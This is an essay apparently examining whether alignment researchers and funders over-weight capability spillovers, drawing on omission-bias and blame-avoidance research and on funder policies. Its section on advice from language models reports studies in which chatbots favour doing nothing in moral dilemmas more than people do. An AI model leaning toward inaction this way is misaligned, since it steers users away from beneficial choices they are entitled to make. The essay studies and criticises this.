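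In most of science, publishing is the normal action, as diving is for a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick. Feldman and colleagues distinguish three things that make an action feel normal: what the person has done before, what the situation calls for and what other people do. All three favor publication for an academic who puts out several papers a year in a department that expects them. At MIRI after 2018, the default was nondisclosure. A bias toward the normal choice should therefore make academics too willing to publish and MIRI researchers too willing to withhold their work.

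Alignment researchers outside such institutes may be somewhere between the two. Feldman and colleagues note that people generally approve of action over inaction, but suggest that they prefer inaction when harm is possible. If so, a newcomer who reads about catastrophe every day could come to see withholding as normal even though most of the field publishes. The anxious newcomers Neel Nanda described would fit this pattern, but nobody knows how common they are.

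Participants in the replication by Jamison and colleagues condemned harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but thought the person who had done nothing would feel slightly more regret. A researcher might likewise expect more criticism for publishing but more private regret for withholding.

### Doing and allowing harm

A defender of caution can accept all of this psychology but deny that it reveals a mistake. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may pass by one person who needs rescuing elsewhere, but may not run over someone lying in the road to reach the five in time, even though one person dies in either case. If publishing a harmful paper is like running someone over, a caution weight above 1 is part of acting rightly.

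Spranca and colleagues reject this view. They cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the differences between acts and omissions are morally trivial. For example, there are only a few ways to talk Lendl into eating the dressing but countless ways to fail to stop him, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally. They add that philosophers who defend the distinction rely on intuitions about particular cases, and that the bias could be producing those intuitions.

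That objection has some force, but every moral theory relies on intuitions somewhere, including the theory that only consequences matter. The experiments show that people draw the distinction, often after careful thought. Calling this pattern a "bias" assumes that they are wrong to draw it, which is a philosophical claim the experiments can't establish.

But the distinction fits publishing less well than it fits Foot's driver. The person in the road gains nothing from the rescue and has a strong complaint against being sacrificed for others, whereas the people a spillover endangers also stand to gain from the safety work. They are more like an unconscious patient who faces a 20% risk from an infection and a 15% risk from the treatment, and few people think a doctor should withhold treatment in that case. Authors also don't build the dangerous system themselves, although knowingly helping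 someone else build it can still be wrong.

The distinction therefore supports some extra weight on spillover harm, especially if the harm would fall on people who gain little from the research. It gives no figure for that weight. It also can't justify inflating the estimate of T, since whether doing harm is worse than allowing it has no bearing on how likely the harm is. (That publication is irreversible is a separate argument for caution.)

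### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they believe the present level is about the best available, and they should explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they simply prefer whatever exists. Bostrom and Ord used the test on arguments against enhancing human intelligence.

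The interpretability team's finding about how models pack concepts into neurons is again a useful example. A reviewer says that publishing it would be bad because the public already knows enough about the insides of these models to help engineers. The quantity at issue is how much the public knows, so the team asks the reviewer whether it would be better if everyone forgot a comparable finding, such as the discovery of induction heads.

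A reviewer who wants to withhold a new finding, and would also prefer that the public forget about induction heads, is at least consistent, and thinks the world would be safer with less of this knowledge. A reviewer who wouldn't want induction heads forgotten has to explain why the public knows roughly the right amount today, when that amount depends largely on which papers happened to come out. One good explanation could be that auditors have already built tools on induction heads, so forgetting them would be disruptive. Another could be that the new finding is much more useful to engineers than induction heads were. If the reviewer can't offer a reason like these, the objection to publishing is suspect.

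Bostrom and Ord also described a stricter version, the double reversal test. Suppose a large interpretability archive is about to go offline for a year, and the reviewer agrees that the team should publish its finding to make up for the loss. When the archive returns, the reviewer is asked whether everyone should now forget the finding, if they could. If the reviewer says no, they prefer a world with both the archive and the finding, which publishing would have given them from the start.

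The test also applies to researchers who think the team should obviously publish. They can imagine a field that has always kept such findings private and ask whether they would campaign to open it. Someone who fails the test needs better reasons, but their decision could still be right.

### Advice from language models

A researcher who is unsure about publishing may now ask an AI model, and some models have shown a stronger omission bias than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models were more likely than the people to endorse doing nothing. The models also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the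 opposite. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception to this second tendency.

The bias seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version that had only learned to predict text, or in one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concluded that companies had introduced the biases by training models to behave the way the companies and their users thought a good chatbot should.

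In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first question, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so it is choosing inaction rather than an outcome. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Gemini also had the opposite bias, choosing to intervene both times in 23% of pairs.

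Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate was 30% on those but 17% on a random sample. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would look biased towards omission. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The models in all these studies are also much weaker than today's best, and within each family Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in the larger models.

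Even a modest bias could matter if hundreds of researchers consult the same model. Human advisers differ, so the errors of anxious and bold ones partly cancel out, but a single model's errors would all lean in the same direction. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering made them more consistent, though it sometimes made them favour action too much. A team can test a model for this bias by asking in one conversation whether to publish a finding and in another whether to stop its scheduled release. If the model answers "no" both times, the team has learned nothing about whether the finding is safe to publish.

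## Blame for spillovers, credit for papers

Someone who weighs acts and omissions equally and estimates benefit and harm correctly may still withhold a paper they expect to do more good than harm. Critics can blame the author for a spillover but not for a tool that auditors never got, so withholding is safer for the author even when publishing would be better for everyone else. This is blame avoidance, choosing the option least likely to bring criticism instead of the one with the best expected outcome.

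*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes former FDA official Henry Miller's recollection that his supervisor accepted the evidence for a new insulin product but delayed approving it for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how blame avoidance differs from a bias. More evidence about the insulin would not have helped, because the supervisor was already convinced. Researchers who learn that they have omission bias can try to correct for it, but those who are avoiding blame will act differently only if other people change what they criticise.

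### Why officials avoid blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians don't need to share this bias to respond sensibly to it. Similarly, people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, so a researcher who wants to avoid criticism will behave much as if they shared that bias, even if they don't.

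Weaver describes politicians who avoid blame by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, passing decisions to someone else, finding scapegoats and joining whichever side is winning. They even give up the power to make decisions that might have earned them credit. An alignment researcher can likewise drop a topic before anyone asks about it, or send the decision to someone more senior. An institute can make secrecy the default, so that nobody has to defend a particular refusal. Any of these can also be good policy, so they don't prove that someone is avoiding blame.

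Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in advance and responding to it afterwards. Outsiders mostly see the responses, such as an author defending a paper that critics have attacked. A researcher who picks a harmless topic to avoid criticism has nothing to defend and leaves no evidence of having avoided it.

Officials seem to be right that blame comes more readily than credit. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when performance looked poor. If people judge researchers the same way, better records of spillovers could bring more blame for harmful papers without more credit for useful ones.

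Blame can also fall on people who fail to act. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Events exposed both errors, but are unlikely to expose a mistaken decision to withhold alignment research. Even after an AI disaster, investigators would have to discover that somebody had an unpublished method that could have prevented it.

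### Accountability and the unapproved drug

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They examined how the answers depended on the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable. Participants were least willing to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. When an unreleased drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed.

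The accountable participants also reasoned about these drugs in more complex ways, so a lack of thought doesn't explain why they delayed. A long, careful memo in favour of withholding a paper is therefore poor evidence that its author wasn't worried about blame.

Tetlock and Boettger suggest that loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforced each other, because approving the drug would impose losses on an identifiable group. The point about identifiable losses fits alignment research less well. If a paper brings advanced AI forward by a day, critics can name its author but not anyone it hurt, which probably makes the blame milder than when a patient dies from a drug's side effect. Tetlock and Boettger also hesitate to call their participants biased, since a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can be reasonable in another.

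Accountability can do harm in other ways too. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) discusses situations in which effective accountability makes decisions worse. In an experiment reported in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), irrelevant information made people's predictions less extreme, and more so when they had to answer for them. A reviewer with the same tendency would rate a clearly safe paper as less safe after reading irrelevant details about it, but would also rate a clearly dangerous one as less dangerous.

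### The regulator who keeps quiet

Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed how a wish to avoid criticism can distort the decisions of officials who want to do a good job. Her main example is a regulator who sets electricity prices. The regulator should order a review to lower a power company's prices if its costs have fallen, and leave prices alone if costs have risen. The regulator can't be certain which has happened, but able regulators are right more often than weak ones.

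The company knows its own costs. It complains in public ("squawks") if the regulator orders a review after costs have risen, but says nothing if the regulator leaves prices alone after costs have fallen, because that mistake makes it money. Outsiders, including the regulator's future employers, therefore hear about only one of the two mistakes.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are right 60% of the time. Outsiders know this and assume that every regulator acts on their own judgement.

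| What outsiders see | Chance they give that the regulator is able |
|---|---|
| No review | 50% |
| A review, and no complaint | 60% |
| A review, and a complaint | 20% |

An able regulator who thinks costs have fallen can expect an average of 56% after ordering a review (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%), more than the 50% for doing nothing. A weak regulator can expect only 44%, so they protect their reputation by doing nothing, even though they think a review is probably right.

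In Leaver's model, able regulators try to make good decisions, while weak ones sometimes leave prices alone regardless of what they think. Weak regulators can't do this every time, because outsiders would then take any review as a sign of ability, and they would be tempted to order one. The more weak regulators care about reputation compared with getting the decision right, the more often they leave prices alone.

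Publishing is like ordering the review, because people hear about harmful papers that were published but not about useful ones that were withheld. The model suggests that researchers who are confident in their judgement will publish, while those who doubt it will withhold too often. That fits the anxious newcomers Neel Nanda described. Their judgement may be poor, but someone who is right 60% of the time still does better by acting on their judgement than by always withholding.

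Leaver tested the model against a rival theory, capture, in which regulators favour companies in return for personal gain. If regulators fear for their reputations, longer terms should lead to more reviews when costs are falling, because officials have less reason to worry about their next job. If companies are buying favours, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because it is cheaper to bribe someone who will stay in office.

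Records from American state utility commissions contradicted the capture theory and were consistent with Leaver's. In Leaver's 2007 working paper, the yearly chance of a review is about 12 percentage points higher under a six-year term than a five-year one for companies with the lowest operating costs, and no different for those with the highest. Household electricity was about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper for each extra year of term. The working paper's estimate that this saves each household about $20 a year assumes use of about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. A household using 10,000, which is closer to the American average, would save about $7.

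An alignment researcher on a one-year grant is in much the same position as a commissioner with a short term, because they must soon apply again. Longer grants might make such researchers less afraid of criticism, but would also reduce the pressure to publish. The comparison is weaker when it comes to critics, because a power company has money at stake and can plan when to complain, while a paper's critics are usually a few people on a forum who happen to have read it.

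### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents generally disagreed with the claims that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. But they predicted that the alignment community as a whole would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

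Almost any useful finding has some probability of advancing capabilities, so only someone with an infinite caution weight could consistently agree with the first statement. A researcher who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would disagree, and so would one who counts it thirty times as heavily. We can therefore infer from the answers that most respondents rejected an absolute ban, but not how much extra weight they gave to spillovers.

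More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests they thought capabilities research was moving too fast for alignment research to add much to it. Some may instead have expected substantial spillovers but thought the safety benefits were larger.

Respondents predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. But they overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, and underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before then. Both errors made colleagues seem more alarmed than they were. Respondents may have assumed that the most worried people on the forums were typical.

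Overestimating disapproval could lead researchers to withhold good work. Suppose a paper would add 3 points to a researcher's reputation, but the researcher sees a 10% chance that critics will blame them for a spillover. If they think the blame would take away 50 points, they expect to lose 5 and will withhold the paper. If it would actually take away 20, the expected loss is only 2, and publishing would have been better for them and for the world. They won't discover this, because nobody reacts to an unpublished paper. Colleagues who notice the researcher's silence may also take it as a sign that the researcher disapproves of publishing. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it because they think the others hold it.

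Researchers who think they know what their audience wants may even change their own opinions to match. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model in which people who know an audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, do the easy thing and adopt a position the audience will accept. In the same model, people who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it. Newcomers who believe the community disapproves of publishing would therefore tend to become more cautious, while researchers who have already published would find more reasons why they were right.

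AE Studio's results can't show that any of this happens, because a researcher can think colleagues see two goals as incompatible without expecting them to attack a paper. Two respondents also complained that the questions on capabilities were unclear. The company had a stake in the answers, which it called particularly interesting for its alignment agenda.

AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One critic, who abandoned the survey because it was long and the questions had problems, suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The sample also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. This answers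 the suspicion that the respondents were outsiders, but their attitudes could still be unusual.

That matters for the main finding because AE Studio compared predictions about the whole community with respondents' own views. If cautious researchers were more likely to skip the survey, the respondents may have predicted the community's views correctly, and there would be less of a misunderstanding to explain. The answers are also from spring 2024, when most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which may have made some researchers more afraid of spillovers and convinced others that their papers hardly matter.

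### Whether LessWrong rewards caution

In the 2023 discussion about publishing interpretability research, one commenter wrote that LessWrong rewards people for being cautious about capabilities "more than is reasonable". The commenter also thought that researchers who have chosen not to pursue capabilities advances can probably ignore the spillovers from their work, because engineers are already trying hard to improve AI and someone who isn't trying is unlikely to help them much.

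The commenter who replied disputed only the second claim. They pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. They also named Gwern, a writer who did not seem to be trying to advance AI but whom several deep learning researchers had called influential. The first commenter doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. The other answered that almost no individual does, but that field-wide publishing norms might change the speed of progress by something like 10%. The first accepted that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought stricter ones would also slow interpretability and do more harm than good.

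Neither commenter gave evidence about what LessWrong rewards. AE Studio's respondents evidently thought their community was cautious, but Nate Soares, writing as So8res, said his main goal in arguing for private interpretability research was to keep it acceptable to say there are any reasons for secrecy. He would have had little need to do that if everyone on the forum already applauded caution.

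Researchers can also earn some credit for withholding an idea if they announce that they are doing so. Someone who writes that they have an idea too dangerous to share looks clever and responsible, and readers can't check whether the idea is any good. This credit encourages people to talk about their caution, and it rewards withholding a worthless idea as much as withholding a dangerous one.

### The rewards for publishing

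Researchers have strong personal reasons to publish. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* notes that publishing is the most obvious way for a newcomer to get noticed by an organisation, and that publications matter more than anything else for an academic career. Publications also give organisations legitimacy, including with grantmakers. Yet most of the direct safety benefit comes from a relatively small group of researchers working on similar problems. The other benefits are vaguer, like attracting people to the field, or personal, like citations.

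A researcher's personal interest is therefore likely to distort the choice of audience most. Moving from a forum post to a major conference may add little direct safety benefit, because the people who would build on the work have already read it. But the conference paper brings the researcher much more credit and reaches many more readers who want to improve capabilities.

Credit is also more dependable than blame. An author can list a paper on their CV as soon as a conference accepts it, but a spillover may take years to appear, and critics may never trace it to the paper. Suppose credit for a paper is worth 3 units to its author, and the paper has a 60% chance of causing a harmful spillover. If critics would trace the spillover to the author one time in 20, the chance of blame is 3%. If blame would mean a loss of 50 units, the expected loss is 1.5 units, so the author gains by publishing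 a paper that will probably do harm.

Prestige also affects which topics people choose. One participant in the 2023 discussion warned against seeking prestige from people who work on capabilities, since they will give the most to work that helps them go faster. Neel Nanda, in his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, said he judged interpretability work by what it taught him about models, not by whether it made them better. He said he would be sad to see a field where the high-status work was pushing hard to make models better.

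Accountability may not correct for these rewards, because researchers answer to different audiences. In an experiment described in *Do the Right Thing*, managers judged 12 advertisements, saw market research on them and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experimenters varied how accountable the managers expected to be for their predictions. They concluded that accountability can make it harder for a diverse group to agree, and may improve its decisions less than people hope. A researcher who answers to a machine learning department may favour evidence that a paper is safe to publish, while one who answers to worried colleagues at a safety institute may favour evidence that it isn't, so the two would struggle to agree.

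### Employers and the word "safety"

A company that profits from stronger AI has a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research, which makes the work easier to defend and may attract people who would otherwise refuse to do it. The description may also be sincere, because a more reliable model is safer in some ways. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries about an organisation called Resolution, which plans to automate alignment research. He expects this to produce a lot of capabilities progress, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. Ngo had a personal grievance, since Resolution had withdrawn a job offer to him, but his argument doesn't depend on it. During the interviews he had shared a document about the problem, but he hadn't pressed Resolution on how it would avoid it. He doesn't say why, though few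 applicants want to press a prospective employer on something like this.

Commenters in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether Anthropic's commercial interests affect its interpretability team. One objected to treating the company as a single unit, since the team did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. The commenter who had brought up Anthropic replied that they had predicted behaviour better by looking at the incentives of whole organisations than at those of teams. They guessed that the interpretability team felt strong pressure to find things the rest of the company could use to improve its models.

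Another participant doubted that managers set such priorities or targets. They thought the team probably chose its own research directions, and that the company influenced its work mainly through hiring and culture. The first commenter then described a subtler pressure. People want to do work that excites their colleagues, and at an AI company the most exciting work tends to improve capabilities. The commenter didn't think this was the main pressure on the team, but would have been surprised if it wasn't substantial.

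None of them offered inside evidence, but the subtler version is quite plausible because it requires neither instructions from management nor bad faith. It could also work in the opposite direction on a team where colleagues mostly admire safety results.

Working for a company may also change what people believe. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, then slowly returning to their earlier cynicism after leaving. If an AI company has the same effect on its researchers, they will sincerely underestimate the harm of a spillover, just as frightened researchers overestimate it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Stephen Casper proposed that only people who have given up any potential windfall should do risky work. Selling shares would remove the financial motive, but colleagues could still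 influence what the researcher believes.

### Independent researchers, academics and lab employees

Independent researchers are probably the most exposed to blame, because the people who might criticise their papers often also decide on their next grant or job. But newcomers among them also have the most to gain from a first paper, because without one they have little to show an employer. A newcomer who judged both incentives accurately would usually publish, so those who withhold may be overestimating the disapproval they would face. Established independent researchers have less to gain from one more paper and a reputation to lose, so blame may influence them more than credit does.

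For academics, credit for papers is almost certainly a stronger incentive than blame for spillovers. Their departments count papers and citations, and most of their colleagues don't regard faster AI progress as a harm. If a capabilities paper builds on their work, a promotion committee will count another citation, though a critic on LessWrong may treat it as evidence of a spillover. An academic who cares about AI risk therefore has to act against their own interests to withhold work. The pressure to publish will be greatest for foundational findings, which have the most potential for harm.

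Employees of AI companies need their employer's permission to publish, and their salaries depend less on papers. They can earn credit inside the company for a finding that improves its models, even if nobody outside hears of it. Outsiders are unlikely to blame an employee for a spillover they can't see. These incentives favour research that helps the company's engineers, whether or not it is published. Counting a company's unpublished papers would overstate its caution, because its engineers may already be using the findings.

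## How funders weigh bad grants against missed ones

Grantmakers gain less from funding research than researchers gain from publishing it. A researcher gets a paper for their CV, while a foundation gets a small share of the credit if the work goes well. If the work does harm, the grant stays in the public record under the foundation's name. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a commenter in a 2026 discussion about the foundation wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Critics can't judge the projects it turned down in 2017 the same way, because most of them left nothing to criticise.

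Funders therefore get censored feedback, just as researchers do. But they are better placed than a researcher who quietly drops an idea. Rejected applicants know they were refused, and if another funder backs the project, the first can see what it was worth. A funder also makes many grants, so one great success can make up for many failures.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued that a foundation should be willing to fund projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally good. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for most of the good. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support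 for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation.

Karnofsky also worried about something close to blame avoidance, in which his staff would think ahead to justifying a grant in public and shy away if the case was hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and different people wrote the public version once decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but is seldom outstanding. Conjecture has almost the opposite rule, which requires every member to agree before a private project becomes public.

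In Karnofsky's example, though, the risky grant prevents no deaths 90% of the time, but it doesn't cause any. An alignment project can do harm if it brings powerful AI closer without making it any safer. Karnofsky noted that his historical examples showed how large an effect philanthropy can have, not whether the effect was good. He suggested deciding how cautiously to approach a project by asking how much damage it could do if it were misguided.

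The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and now says more about harm. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of its policy, it accepts that nearly all ambitious grants could have a negative outcome and says it aims for projects where "the worst case is acceptable". It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which it treats as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

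Unlike correcting an optimistic estimate, applying the worst-case test strictly would be over-cautious, because the test ignores how unlikely the worst case is. The worst plausible result of a major interpretability finding is that it helps someone build an AI nobody can control, which no one would call acceptable. A funder who refused every project with an unacceptable worst case would support almost no foundational alignment research. The foundation has supported a good deal of it, so its staff evidently don't apply the test strictly.

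### When screening pays

In 2023 a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, warned new donors about adverse selection. If a well-known project still has no money, other funders may have already looked at it and refused for good reasons, some of them private. Donors who don't ask them why may end up funding the projects everyone else rejected. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse.

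A commenter from Manifund, a platform for funding projects, thought making a bad grant mattered less than missing a great one, and noted that a startup investor is happy to back 99 failures to get one Facebook. Another commenter replied that an investor can lose only the money, but a research funder might back someone who handles dangerous information badly.

The first commenter agreed that the answer depends on how large the harms are, and illustrated this with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the small-harm set, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about nothing. Funding all of them yields 1000 − 400 = +600. In the large-harm set, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth −1000 each, so funding everything yields 2000 − 3000 = −1000.

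Suppose a funder screens the projects first and stops 75% of the harmful ones but also 30% of the successful ones. The average results would be as follows.

| Policy | Small-harm set | Large-harm set |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1000 |
| Fund nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Imperfect screening | +600 | +650 |
| Perfect screening | +1000 | +2000 |

The same screening gains 1,650 in the large-harm set and nothing in the small-harm set, where the successes it loses cancel out the harms it prevents. If screening stops a share c of harmful projects and mistakenly stops a share r of successes, it gains 400c − 1000r in the small-harm set and 3000c − 2000r in the large-harm set. In the small-harm set, it therefore helps only if r is less than 0.4c. In the large-harm set, even rejecting projects at random would help, because funding nothing is better than funding everything.

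A funder with a caution weight above 2.5 would refuse to fund the small-harm set as a whole, and the world would lose 600. No funder with a caution weight of 1 or more would fund the whole large-harm set.

The example leaves out the cost of the 95 duds. Funding the entire small-harm set yields 6 per grant. A funder who picked only ten projects, with a 30% chance of including the success and no chance of including a harmful one, would average 30 per grant. When money is short, a funder has good reason to reject most proposals even if none could do harm.

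Nobody knows which set alignment research resembles. The commenter's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first. His example was his own company, Manifold, which two other funders had turned down. The fund's grantmaker was less confident. In another discussion, he wrote that one unexpectedly bad grant might cancel the good done by all the others, and that he didn't think any project aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm.

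He also worried that grants could go wrong together. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 55% chance of being worth +1 and a 45% chance of being worth −1. If the results are independent, the total has about an 82% chance of being positive. If every grant depends on the same assumption, so that they all succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 55%. Spillovers could easily cause this shared failure, because most alignment grants assume that the research will help safety more than it speeds up AI.

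### What the Long-Term Future Fund turns down

According to the grantmaker's 2023 post, the fund and others reject projects mainly because the expected results don't justify the cost. The post describes nine anonymised cases, chosen partly because they involved a risk of harm. The most common reason among them was mediocre results from the applicant's earlier grant. Several other reasons concerned the applicant's competence or integrity.

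Only one of the nine was about capabilities. The application was full of buzzwords and came with endorsements, but after careful reading the fund's staff couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. They doubted that it was alignment research at all, so they weren't turning down good alignment research for fear that it would also advance capabilities.

The post includes one case of too much caution. The grantmaker noticed a few warning signs in an applicant's history and began to investigate. He then learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He called it a good example of how caution can be "excessively costly or net negative".

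The case is weak evidence about spillovers, because the funder's concern was the applicant's record. The good outcome doesn't prove that he was wrong to investigate. If he did make a mistake, it did little harm because another funder paid for the project. But he could learn how the project turned out only because that other funder had been less careful.

The fund's managers described a moderate position on capabilities spillovers. The same grantmaker thought the most obvious way for the fund's projects to do net harm was to advance capabilities more than safety, and that his colleagues were quite aware of this risk. But he expected the fund to do worse at preventing spillovers than a sensible donor focused only on that, because the fund was also trying to do good in other ways. He tried to flag possible harms in the fund's alignment grants, but said that possibly none of his flags had been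 about capabilities. He also thought his colleagues were more optimistic than most people on LessWrong about aligning AI with methods close to current ones, and he expected work on those methods to have larger spillovers than other approaches.

He added that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well and that he couldn't have named the ten worst. So it may have funded projects with serious spillovers without finding out. He also mentioned a few grants he liked that the fund couldn't make for legal or public-relations reasons. Someone at the fund tried to find other funders for the most promising ones. Declining a grant for public-relations reasons is a form of blame avoidance, but he didn't say that any of these were alignment projects.

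Whether the fund supports a project close to its threshold seems to depend mainly on how much money it has. The fund once published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including $65,000 for a test of whether language models pursue goals and $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a network with readable programs. It told donors that more money would let it support more projects like these.

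### Criteria in recent funding calls

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, which covered 21 areas. Neither the main text, *Request for Proposals* (2025), nor the detailed guide to the areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), makes capabilities spillovers a criterion for any of them. We would expect to find such a criterion if fear of spillovers strongly shaped funders' decisions.

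In a few places the guide treats capability as an advantage. Ideally, applicants proposing entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence would show that their method could compete with current language models in computing efficiency. Another research area covers using a model's internals to bring out its full abilities during safety tests, and the guide notes that strong versions of this could serve as "understandable post-training capability augmentation". A reviewer who gave caution a high weight would be unlikely to list that as an attraction.

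Some of the other rules may reduce spillovers by accident. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, and proposals in that area had to study cases where the model competently pursues a bad goal. Open Philanthropy excluded ordinary mistakes, such as made-up facts, because it expected them to disappear as companies improved their models. This exclusion also rules out some of the research that companies would find most useful.

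The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a similar programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team can deliver. Applicants had to pass all five, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The closest criterion to a spillover test is feasibility, which includes "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but in context this seems to mean risks to the project's completion. Under actionability, applicants explain how they will spread their findings and how the work fits the needs of industry or regulators. On the first-stage form they describe the problem, the deliverables and the budget, but no question covers who else might use the results, so a project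 with more expected harm than benefit could pass.

The programme's scope is just as broad. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers both how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to and how to design systems that don't try. Thinking Machines, an AI company, lists how easily others can implement and reproduce a method among the criteria in its *Safety Research Grants* call. Methods that meet this criterion will reach more auditors and more engineers.

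AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications to its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One of the three projects it highlights is a new way of training networks whose results should be easier to predict. The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks can make training converge faster and improve performance. Faster training is the kind of spillover that worries people. AISI may have decided that predictable training was worth that risk, or may not have considered the question.

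The published criteria are evidence against strong claims that funders are too cautious about spillovers. If anything, they suggest that funders pay spillovers too little attention. Reviewers could still have rejected some projects over spillovers without a formal criterion, and unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project got no individual feedback that would have shown this. Each funder in the project's coalition may also apply its own criteria. But the coalition includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, and these companies have little commercial reason to reject research because it might improve their models.

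### Too few grantmakers

Good projects may also go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. In a 2026 recruitment post, a manager at Coefficient Giving wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The foundation expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor alone, but it often finished a hiring round with fewer people than planned.

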